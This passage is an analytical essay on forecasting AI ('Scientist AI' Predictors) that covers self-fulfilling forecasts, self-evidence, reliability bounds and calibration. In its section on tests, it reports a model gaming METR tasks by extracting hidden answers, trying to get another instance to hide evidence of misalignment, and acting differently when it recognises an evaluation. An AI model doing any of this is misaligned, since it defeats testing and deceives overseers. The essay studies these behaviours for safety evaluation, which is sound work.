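The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. One can often find it by starting from no answer and adding each probability that results. Heitzig doesn't discuss a case like the government's, but his method is easy to apply to it. Suppose the officials cancel if they get no answer, or if any number they take seriously is 3% or more.

1. With no answer, they cancel, and the risk is 2.0%. The set is now {2.0%}.
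2. An official who reads 2.0% deploys, and the risk is 3.5%. The set is now {2.0%, 3.5%}.
3. An official who believes the 3.5%, or takes both numbers seriously, cancels, and the risk is 2.0%. That number is already in the set, so the process stops.

The report is therefore "2.0% or 3.5%", and it remains correct whatever the officials do. If they would deploy when they got no answer, the process would start from 3.5% and end with the same set. Heitzig proves that a smallest set always exists, even where no single number is consistent. The proof uses a theorem about order-preserving maps that applies even if the reaction isn't continuous.

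The set is still less useful to the government than the two separate answers, which give the same numbers but also show which option each one belongs to. An official who focuses on the 2.0% will deploy the system and face a risk of 3.5%. The report was accurate because it included the 3.5%, but it didn't help the official avoid this mistake.

Fixing a rule in advance also leaves room for judgement, because someone has to choose the rule. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% are each self-consistent, meaning that the actual chance would match the forecast once she and her investors had seen it. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%, so it excludes the 80% and 90% forecasts. A variant that must include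 every self-consistent forecast gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. The founder would probably act differently depending on which report she received, and Heitzig accepts that choosing between the two rules is a real modelling decision.

The designers make that decision before anyone asks a question, which is a clear improvement on letting the oracle choose case by case. But the Predictor still has to estimate f, including the effects of reports that nobody has ever published. If those estimates are skewed, the rule will produce a skewed set.

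### Choosing among consistent answers

Bengio and colleagues keep the single number and leave the choice to the Scaffold. The auditable criteria they would accept include the size of the mismatch between a report and its consequences, calibration on the training data, and the predicted probability of harm. The last criterion lets the Scaffold choose the less harmful of two consistent forecasts. In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal answer about the future. Heitzig offers his smallest set as a candidate for the same step, but notes that it doesn't fit neatly because the Scaffold releases one output and his rule returns a set.

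The difference matters in the bank example, where forecasts of 2% and 90% would each prove about right. The harm criterion selects 2%, which calms the depositors and saves the bank. Reporting both numbers would be more candid, but a nervous depositor who saw 90% might withdraw everything and start the run. Forecasts have these effects whether or not the forecaster considers them, so for bank runs the harm criterion seems the better policy, if the harm estimates are good. But an institution that uses it is openly steering events with its forecasts, and depositors who read 2% don't learn that 90% would have been equally accurate.

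The harm criterion is harder to defend when the government asks about overall risk. No consistent number exists for that question, so the Scaffold would select the report with the least harmful effect. Any figure of 3% or more would qualify, because it would make the officials cancel. That result is safe in this example, but the Scaffold would be choosing a number to produce a decision that belongs to the government. Asking about each option separately leaves the Scaffold almost nothing to choose, so it makes sense to settle the wording of the question before debating tie-breaking rules.

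Sets may be more useful to the government for expressing uncertainty about the risk of deployment itself. Heitzig proposes that a guardrail use a range of harm estimates and check the upper end, so that it can allow an action, refuse it or defer the decision. If the estimates for do(deploy) ran from 2.8% to 4.4%, the officials' 3% limit would fall inside the range, giving them grounds to postpone the decision and look for better evidence.

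## Which evidence about itself a predictor may use

People assessing the Predictor can consult its test scores, training logs, audits and incident reports. The Predictor could use these records too, but someone has to supply them, because its training data were complete before it was trained. A user can include a record in the context of a query, which affects only that answer and leaves the weights unchanged. Developers can also add the record to the dataset for the next training run, which produces a different network.

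### Where the records come from

Scores on resolved questions are the most direct evidence. A tester compares the probabilities the network gave with what later happened, such as whether 3,000 patches caused damage. The network could affect its score by recognising the test or, for questions about the future, by influencing the outcome. The scores are evidence of how often the network errs on questions of that kind, but an average can hide where it errs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues that people should be able to anticipate where an AI system will fail, imagines six self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, and another's depends on how foggy it is. A passenger about to cross foggy mountains would learn little from that average, so testers should also record the conditions of each case.

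Developers produce the records of design and training, such as the source code and training logs. The network can't have shaped records that predate it, unless an earlier version helped to write the code or prepare the data. These records are the best available evidence about consequence invariance, which Bengio and colleagues hope to secure by how they define the training objective. An inspector can read the code that chooses between saved versions of the network and check whether it uses real-world outcomes. But an inspector can't tell from the code which of many possible networks a particular run produced.

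An outside audit helps only if the auditors are free to publish bad news. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has agreed different terms for an assessment inside OpenAI. According to Apollo's announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The system can influence an audit that relies on its answers, just as it can influence a test. An audit can also examine the quality of other evidence. Transluce's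 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Researchers who inspect a network's internals work from its weights and activations, so their findings don't depend on what it outputs. Developers can still spoil this evidence by training the network until the inspection finds nothing. METR praises OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. Inspection supports claims about particular structures in the network, to the extent that the tools work. Šekrst points out that researchers often develop these tools on small or medium-sized models and then apply the results to much larger ones.

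Bengio and colleagues also suggest training many networks from independent random starts, grouping those with similar training loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

The system's own past statements are the only records here that it produces alone. A log in which the system calls itself reliable establishes only that it made the claim. Under Šekrst's Causation Condition, such a statement is evidence about an inner state only if that state helped to cause it. In the models Šekrst studied, stock denials of consciousness were common in a small set of example dialogues used late in training but almost absent from the much larger pretraining text. The denials are therefore evidence about the dialogues, and the same would be true of a trained claim to be conscious. Past forecasts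 are more useful because they can be scored against outcomes. For example, a 70% chance of rain on 3 May, logged on 1 May, can be scored on 4 May.

Incident reports, customers' logs and the news record the observed effects of using the system. By definition, the system has shaped these effects. These are the only records from real working conditions, where attackers adapt and reviewers get tired, and they support claims about what happened there. They are also the records developers are most likely to use as a reward in training.

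### A test of legitimacy

A record can reasonably count among the Predictor's evidence about itself if it meets three conditions:

- It enters as an ordinary dated record from a named source.
- It could have come out badly for the system.
- Its use gives training no reason to favour answers with particular effects.

The Predictor can use names and dates to judge how reliable a record is. Communication acts in the Scientist AI's dataset already carry a source, a venue and a timestamp, which should help the system discount unreliable sources. "The network with this checksum returned 0.4% for patch 118" can take the factual form because a computer ran that computation, but "The network is safe" has to enter as a claim by the auditor or the developer. The date shows whether an audit examined these weights or an earlier version, and whether a forecast was made before the event.

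The requirement that a record could have come out badly follows from Bayes' rule. A record supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the official thinks a guardrail is 80% likely to be sound, and an audit passes 95% of sound guardrails and 30% of unsound ones. A pass raises the probability to about 93%:

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93

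Suppose the developer quietly commissions five independent audits and publishes one that the guardrail passed. An unsound guardrail has an 83% chance of passing at least one of the five, so the published audit raises the probability that the guardrail is sound from 80% to only about 83%. If the system would have made a statement of safety whether or not the guardrail was sound, that statement leaves the probability at 80%.

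The formal design allows for this correction because its dataset includes variables that indicate which records the collectors selected, and P_n conditions on the selection as well as the content. But the Predictor can't correct for four missing audits if it has no evidence of them, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyze adversarial selection of data.

Q may need a filter on its evidence because it only approximates P_n, and a thousand copies of a self-endorsement could mislead it much as a thousand copies of "the Earth is flat" could. P_n itself would not need one, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner uses all its evidence and gives worthless records no weight. A record that fails the test because it could not have come out badly can stay in the dataset as a fact about what someone claimed, provided nobody cites it as support. The third condition is stricter, because it restricts what developers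 may do even with an accurate and informative record.

### Deployment data waits for the next training run

Suppose a guardrail goes into service in January, and by March three patches it approved have caused outages. Under the 2026 rule, the developers may write three dated records of the outages, add them to the original n records, and train a new Predictor on the enlarged dataset. They may not adjust the current network in response to the outages. They may choose between its saved versions using only measurements from the fixed dataset, not outage counts.

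The bank case shows why a Predictor may be trained on a record of its forecasts and their outcomes but shouldn't be rewarded for those outcomes. If the system publishes a 90% forecast and the bank fails, rewarding the forecast's accuracy also rewards causing the bank run. A record that the system published 90% on Monday and the bank failed on Wednesday is only evidence of what happens after such a forecast is published. A Predictor trained on that record should become more confident that publishing 90% causes a bank run, but its training doesn't reward it for causing one. Bengio and colleagues add that the training signal can't reward an attempt to manipulate future data, since the current training run uses only the fixed dataset.

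Their argument covers a single run, and repeated retraining complicates it. Each Predictor's answers change the world that supplies the next Predictor's data. This loop can distort the data even if nothing rewards the distortion. For example, if a guardrail blocks 400 of 10,000 patches, no one learns what those 400 would have done. If 300 were harmless, the next Predictor has no outcomes to correct the excess caution, which may then persist through many rounds of training. Developers could reduce the problem by running a random sample of blocked patches on an isolated copy of the firm's systems.

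A more serious kind of feedback returns when people choose between Predictors by their results. Suppose a company trains eight Predictors a year with different settings, deploys them all, and keeps the settings of the one with the happiest customers. Every training run obeys the rule, but the company is still selecting settings by the consequences of deployment. Choosing one of eight gives 3 bits of selection, so ten years give 30 bits, enough to pick out a combination of settings as rare as one in a billion.

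Whether 30 bits is dangerous depends on how rare dangerous Predictors are. Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail must make 10,000 coordinated errors before the harm occurs. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous fraction would be 10^(−20,000). Finding such a Predictor by selection alone would take about 66,000 bits, so 30 would be negligible. But Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single setting made all the errors likely together, for instance by leading the network to underrate harm everywhere, 30 bits would be more than enough to find a dangerous Predictor. Starting each run from the previous network's weights would increase the danger, because accidental quirks could pass from one network to the next.

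Retiring a system after an accident also selects on consequences, and no sensible rule would forbid it. Developers could at least choose between training runs by explicit, audited criteria, as the Scaffold must when it chooses between outputs. A decision to retire any system that causes a harm defined in advance supplies at most one bit of information about consequences, while ranking every version by customer satisfaction each month supplies many more and favours answers that customers like to hear.

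### What a clean record can support

Suppose a guardrail has reviewed n patches and never approved a harmful one. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean cases, the bound is about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million clean cases. One failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

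These figures depend on what counts as a case. If one patch in 500 is harmful, 3,000 patches include about six harmful ones. The record then supports the claim that at most 0.1% of reviews end in a harmful approval. But a guardrail that missed 39% of harmful patches would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. To show that it misses at most 0.1% of harmful patches, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 harmful patches.

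The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 patches come from 30 software projects, and the guardrail either handles every patch in a project correctly or fails on all of them. The record then contains only 30 independent cases, so the bound is about 10%. Some cases may also look clean only because nobody has found the damage yet.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the consequences for critical software in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993). A familiar requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian version of the argument, someone who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should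 give roughly even odds to another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, 3,000 clean reviews would give about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 are clean, and about a 9% chance that the next 30,000 are.

An ideal reasoner could be more confident than this, but only by using other evidence, such as the design records. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with evidence about design and engineering practice makes it possible to demonstrate higher reliability, but not high enough to meet requirements this strict.

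A track record can't realistically answer the government's question about catastrophe. Each case would be a ten-year deployment, and the invented risks were 3.5% with the system and 2.0% without it. To tell those rates apart, a conventional trial (5% significance, 80% power) would need about 1,900 governments in each group. The world has only about 200 countries, and the trial could detect a difference only after catastrophes had happened. Near misses and simulated disasters are more plentiful, but using them as evidence about real catastrophes requires a theory connecting the two.

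The bound also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Once attackers study what the guardrail approves, they will send different patches, and 3,000 earlier clean reviews become weak evidence. The accuracy claim in the 2026 paper has a similar limit. Confident mistakes should become rare across the queries in deployment, but some unusual queries may still get overconfident answers. Bengio and colleagues compare these errors to the failures of established scientific theories when experiments reach untested conditions.

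When the developers add the three outages to the dataset and retrain, they get a network with a new checksum and no track record. The old network's 3,000 reviews are evidence only about what this kind of training tends to produce, so the developers have to test the new one.

### When a model recognises the test or exploits the scoring

The 3/n rule assumes that each result is genuine, and METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how risky that assumption can be. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected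 more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The result depends on how METR scores those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
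| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Treating the attempts as missing data left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Similarly, if a tester omits every patch for which a guardrail returned "no prediction", a guardrail that abstains on all the hard cases will look nearly perfect.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, sometimes worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026. They compared six models' behaviour in a safety test of whether models respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. References to being evaluated appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5%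 of real ones. The models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases.

The models' beliefs about what the test was measuring seem to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

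An informal experiment suggests that a test can work on one version of a model and mislead on the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single environment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly warns that a test environment realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to its successor. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a similar change in Chinese models, which went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

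Test recognition weakens the 3/n bound because it leaves fewer informative cases. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so that only unrecognised cases reveal how it acts in real use. At the recognition rates Hsu and Arnesen found, 3,000 clean cases would include between 489 and 1,290 unrecognised ones. The upper bound would rise from 0.1% to between 0.23% and 0.61%. The true bound could be higher still, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

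These findings come from AI agents, which developers commonly train by rewarding success. A Predictor that meets the Scientist AI's specification would have no stake in its test score. But a tester can't assume that a particular network meets the specification, because the network's track record is supposed to help establish whether it does. The dangers that Bengio and colleagues want their safety argument to cover include a system that behaves safely under evaluation and differently in deployment.

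Better behaviour can make a record harder to interpret. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misalignment.

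Testers can measure part of this problem by planting failures and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60%, then 3,000 apparently clean cases count as only about 1,800, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.17%. This correction assumes that real failures are no harder to detect than planted ones, which is doubtful if the model is trying to hide them.

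## What the system's confidence in an answer says about that answer

Clean records and planted failures show how often a guardrail errs across many cases, but an engineer judging one patch usually has only the system's estimate and its stated confidence in that estimate. Suppose a firm blocks any patch with a 5% or greater chance of causing serious damage, and the guardrail estimates a 3% chance for a new patch, with an error interval from 1% to 12%. What the engineer can conclude depends on which errors the interval covers.

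### Three gaps between an answer and the truth

The 3% may be wrong because of the approximation gap, which is the difference between Q and the ideal reasoner's probability, P_n. With the same data and unlimited computation, the answer might have been 8%.

There is also an evidence gap between P_n and the world. The patch may use a kind of attack that left no trace in the data, or the prior may give too little weight to the theory that would have predicted it. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues assumed that at least one candidate causal model is correct, because candidates can be written in any natural language, mathematics or computer code. Their safety theorem also measures risk by P_n, and they acknowledge that it leaves open whether the data contain enough information for P_n to reflect the relevant hazards.

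The meaning gap is the difference between the question the engineer meant and the one Q answered. The engineer may have been worried about a data leak, but "serious damage" could also mean an outage. If Q gives the outage reading a weight of 7/8 and a risk of 2%, and the leak reading a weight of 1/8 and a risk of 10%, the average is 3%. That figure accurately reflects Q's uncertainty about what the question means, but the risk the engineer cares about is 10%.

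Bengio and colleagues want ambiguity to show up as uncertainty in this way, so that Q never confidently rules out the intended reading unless the data justify it. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictory versions of the same claim. Here, replacing "serious damage" with "a data leak" would move the estimate from 3% to 10% and reveal the problem. The test would miss a misreading that stays the same under every rewording.

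### What more computation can reveal

The system's estimates are most informative about the approximation gap. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues introduced the term "computational uncertainty" for uncertainty that more computation, rather than more data, would reduce. The engineer can look for it by having the Explainer propose several fresh sets of intermediate statements and comparing the resulting estimates. If they are 3%, 9%, 4% and 7%, the network hasn't converged on an answer. P_n would give the same number whichever set was used, so at least three of the four estimates differ from it.

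A stable estimate is weaker evidence, because the network may keep missing the same theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to exploring mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The explorer can measure the height of any spot she visits, but can't be sure she has found every mountain without visiting every spot. Suppose the network has found two equally weighted theories, which put the risk at 2% and 4%. It gets 3% every time it averages them. If a third theory deserves the same weight and puts the risk at 30%, P_n is 12%, far outside the range of the two theories the network found. Bengio and colleagues propose supplying all existing human theories as hypotheses, which at least prevents the system from overlooking ideas that people have already had.

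Theories can also disagree when there is no approximation gap. In the earlier example of an action with an 80% risk under one theory and none under another, P_n was exactly 40%. More computation wouldn't change that figure, but one decisive experiment might move it to 80% or zero. A wide spread between the theories' estimates is therefore a sign that the evidence is thin, though the evidence can also be poor when the estimates agree, since every theory may omit the same new kind of attack.

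A user can also ask Q how likely it is that "P_n(serious damage | patch) is below 5%". An ideal reasoner would know whether this is true, so an answer of 80% reflects only computational uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 standard of "epistemic caution" also compares Q's answers with P_n. At a level of 10%, Q violates the standard if it gives an answer below 5% when P_n is above 10%, or above 95% when P_n is below 90%. For example, an estimate of 3% is a violation if P_n is 12%, but not if P_n is also 3%, even if the patch belongs to a class that causes damage half the time.

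Some methods, such as scoring how unfamiliar an input is, address a little more of the evidence gap. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, explain that a high score means the training data provide little information about the right prediction, but that such scores are generally ill-defined without assumptions about how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

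Another method, from *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), trains a network on pairs of independent answers to the same question and shows it one answer before it predicts the other. If the first answer improves its prediction of the second, the network lacked knowledge it could have had. This happens with an obscure factual question, where one person's answer helps a great deal to predict another's, but not with a fair coin, where one toss doesn't help to predict the next. The method needs questions that can be answered more than once, so it doesn't work for a single event such as a bank's failure this month.

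### Why an ideal Bayesian is certain of its own calibration

Suppose training has closed the approximation gap, so Q equals P_n. The engineer might still want to know whether events the system gives a 3% probability happen 3% of the time. A 1982 theorem shows why asking the system is a poor way to find out.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid considered a weather forecaster who gives a daily probability of rain, knowing whether it rained on each previous day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that all the forecasts follow from one prior by the rules of probability. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must assign probability one to being well calibrated in the long run.

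The proof depends on a simple average. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and subtract the forecast p from the outcome. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected difference is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (0 − p) = 0

This is true every day, whatever has happened before. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that, according to the forecaster's own probabilities, the average difference shrinks to zero. The same holds for an average over only some of the days, such as those with a forecast near 30%, provided there are infinitely many of them and a rule selects each one before its outcome is known.

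All of this holds even if the prior is bad. Imagine a forecaster who is certain that each day independently has a 30% chance of rain. It then rains on 600 of the first 1,000 days. The forecaster still says 30% for the next day and remains certain that the long-run frequency will be 30%, treating the first 1,000 days as a fluke. *Experts Don't Cheat* makes the general point that a coherent Bayesian can learn something about the sequence from its own poor calibration, but will never see it as a reason to change its method of inference. If asked whether its forecasts will prove calibrated in the long run, a coherent Bayesian will answer "yes" whatever the facts.

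The Scientist AI's prior is much broader because it gives every candidate causal model some weight, and the AI would soon raise its forecast to around 60%. But before seeing any data, an ideal reasoner with that prior would have been just as certain that its forecasts would be calibrated in the long run.

Dawid's forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A Predictor has fixed training data and no memory between queries, so it gets no such feedback unless a user supplies it. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback, a forecaster that regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if it also regards them as independent.

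For example, 1,000 patches might come from one supplier whose patches either all carry a 1% risk or all carry a 5% risk, with equal probability. P_n gives each patch a 3% risk, but the ideal reasoner is almost certain that the share causing damage will be near 1% or 5%. If asked whether its forecasts will be calibrated on this batch, it should say "probably not". This reply is more useful because the engineer learns from it that the errors will be correlated. It still follows entirely from the prior and the data, so the reasoner would give it even if the true risk were 20%.

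### Replies to Dawid

Dawid thought the theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory that coherence is what makes beliefs rational. Oakes (1985) added that no prior can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence. An adversary can make any forecaster miscalibrated by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Attackers do something similar when they submit malicious patches only after learning that a guardrail rates them as safe.

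Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster fails to be calibrated on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that some of the worst cases are rare in an intuitive sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a combined probability of zero. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, answered that every forecaster fails on typical sequences if size is measured topologically instead. On this view, Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain they will succeed at a task even though they know they would fail in most of the possibilities, in the topological sense of "most".

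Belot's result doesn't show that failure is likely. In the same topological sense, the share of heads in a typical sequence of coin tosses never converges, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero. The dispute does show that the forecaster's confidence in avoiding the bad sequences comes from its prior, which is what is in question. Belot sees no special problem for practical statisticians, who care little about infinite sequences.

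Others dispute whether long-run frequencies are the right test. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that they have no relevance to the probability of any particular event, and defines calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. Every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated by that definition, so a system that truthfully said it was calibrated would tell the engineer only that it was coherent.

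Even ordinary calibration doesn't require informative forecasts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) points out that a forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve long-run calibration on any sequence by adding randomness to the forecasts, if the outcomes can't depend on the random draws. The added randomness makes the forecasts less accurate.

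A stricter test requires forecasts to be calibrated on every subset of days that a computer program could pick in advance. According to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), Dawid proved in 1985 that two forecasters who pass this test must eventually agree almost everywhere. Calibration in this stricter sense is much more informative, but only with unlimited data.

The Bayesian's certainty does have one use, which is to give other people something to test. Dawid has proposed treating a probabilistic theory as false if an event it gave probability one in advance does not happen. When an interviewer objected in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that probability one seems impractical, Dawid agreed that it was "completely unachievable" and said he hadn't really meant it.

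Calibration can be tested well enough on a finite sample. If a guardrail gives each of 1,000 patches a 3% chance of causing damage and treats them as independent, its probabilities imply that about 30 will cause damage, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. If 60 do, the engineer has good reason to reject those probabilities, no matter how high a probability the system assigns to being calibrated in the long run.

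### Passing on the estimate and failing on the interval

The engineer's patch passes if the firm applies its 5% limit to the 3% estimate, but fails if the firm applies it to the upper end of the interval, 12%. The firm has to choose between these rules before it can use the interval.

A respectable argument for ignoring the interval is that if the 3% is a proper average over all the values P_n might have, it is already the right probability of damage and accounts for the uncertainty about P_n. An 82% chance that P_n is 1% and an 18% chance that it is 12% also average to about 3%.

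A network's reported figure may not be a proper average, however. Suppose there is a 30% chance that P_n is 1%, a 40% chance that it is 3%, and a 30% chance that it is 12%. The most likely value is 3%, but the average is

0.3 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.3 × 12% = 5.1%

So the patch narrowly fails even without a cautious rule. When an interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, the engineer should ask which of these figures the 3% represents.

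Attackers give the firm another reason to look at the upper end. Someone who can submit 50 versions of a malicious patch will keep the one with the lowest rating, which is likely to be one that Q has rated too low. Q's estimates might be right on average over all patches and still be too low for the ones attackers choose.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how much stricter the guardrail's threshold should be when the estimate is uncertain. If Q is very likely to be within δ of P_n, then an estimate below 5% − δ supports the claim that P_n is below 5%. With a δ of 1 percentage point, an estimate of 3% passes. With a δ of 9 points, which allows for a P_n of 12% when the estimate is 3%, even an estimate of zero would fail. If the firm applied its largest margin to every patch, it would block them all, so it needs margins that vary with the difficulty of the question.

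The firm can save effort by spending its extra computation on patches with estimated risks near the 5% limit, since it blocks a patch whether the risk is 40% or 90%. Canal and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player can keep $20 or pay it to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. Opening the box is worthwhile if the chance that it holds the money is above 20%, because a 20% chance of $100 is worth $20 on average. (They put the threshold at 25%, but their calculation counts the $20 twice.) An AI adviser's confidence needs to be accurate only around 20%, since the player will open the box whether the chance is 60% or 90%.

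That makes delay sensible when the interval runs from 1% to 12%. If further computation narrows it to between 2% and 4%, the patch passes under both rules. The narrower interval still describes only the distance between Q and P_n, so it doesn't cover an attack missing from the data or a misunderstanding of "serious damage".

### Who checks the interval

The interval is another output of the system, so it can be wrong too. The engineer could ask for the system's confidence in the 12%, and then its confidence in that reply, but each answer would come from the same weights and data. To find out whether the intervals are reliable, somebody has to compare them with something other than the system's own outputs.

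To test how well the system estimates its approximation gap, developers could build small artificial worlds with few enough theories for a program to calculate P_n exactly. If the system gives 1,000 intervals that should each have a 90% chance of containing the exact answer, about 900 should contain it. Canal and colleagues list the share of intervals that contain the answer, known as coverage, as a standard measure alongside the intervals' average width. Both measures are necessary because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the answer. Success in a small world may not carry over to a large one, where the network can miss far more theories. Bengio and colleagues leave the measurement of computational uncertainty to future work.

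Comparing the estimates with real outcomes tests more things at once. If the guardrail gives each of 1,000 patches a 1% to 12% chance of causing damage and 200 of them do, something is wrong. But the count doesn't show whether the network approximated P_n badly, the data were poor or the testers counted kinds of damage that Q didn't cover. A count of 30 would fall within that range, but it wouldn't show that each estimate was right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

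A separate model can make the check more specific. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a system's estimate of its own uncertainty from an outside predictor of where the system will succeed. The outside predictor can make its forecast before the system runs, and the same approach can be used on other AI systems. It might learn that the guardrail's intervals are too narrow for patches to encryption code. Somebody then has to check the outside predictor against outcomes, so the series of checks ends with outcomes whether or not a separate model is used.

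### Measurements on language models

Most of the experimental evidence on whether a neural network can learn to judge its own answers comes from language models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported influential tests on models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models assigned to their answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, although the subject matter hadn't changed.

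In another test, a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that its answer was true. It judged better if it first saw several other answers it had generated to the same question, much as the Explainer is supposed to help Q. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target. Models trained this way on trivia could partly predict their success on other kinds of task, but they were less well calibrated on those tasks.

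Training with rewards can damage calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after this stage on a set of exam questions. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. This error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of answers with similar confidence. Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in a reward-trained model, but they largely repaired it by adjusting a single number to make all the model's probabilities less extreme. That model had apparently kept much of its information about which answers were more reliable.

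Rewards also affect whether a model answers "I don't know" or guesses. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests encourage guessing, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They suggest telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 75%, the deduction is 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average.

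OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, despite nearly three times as many errors.

Declining is also the right response to some questions that have no answer as posed. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. These failures partly involve the meaning gap, since a model that answers an incomplete question has to guess what the user meant.

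The effect of reward training on calibration depends on what is rewarded. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence, then subtracted a penalty from its reward equal to the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% confidence, but 0.30 if it reports 100%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, calibration error was about 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone, while accuracy was nearly the same. Calibration also improved on unfamiliar datasets, though by less.

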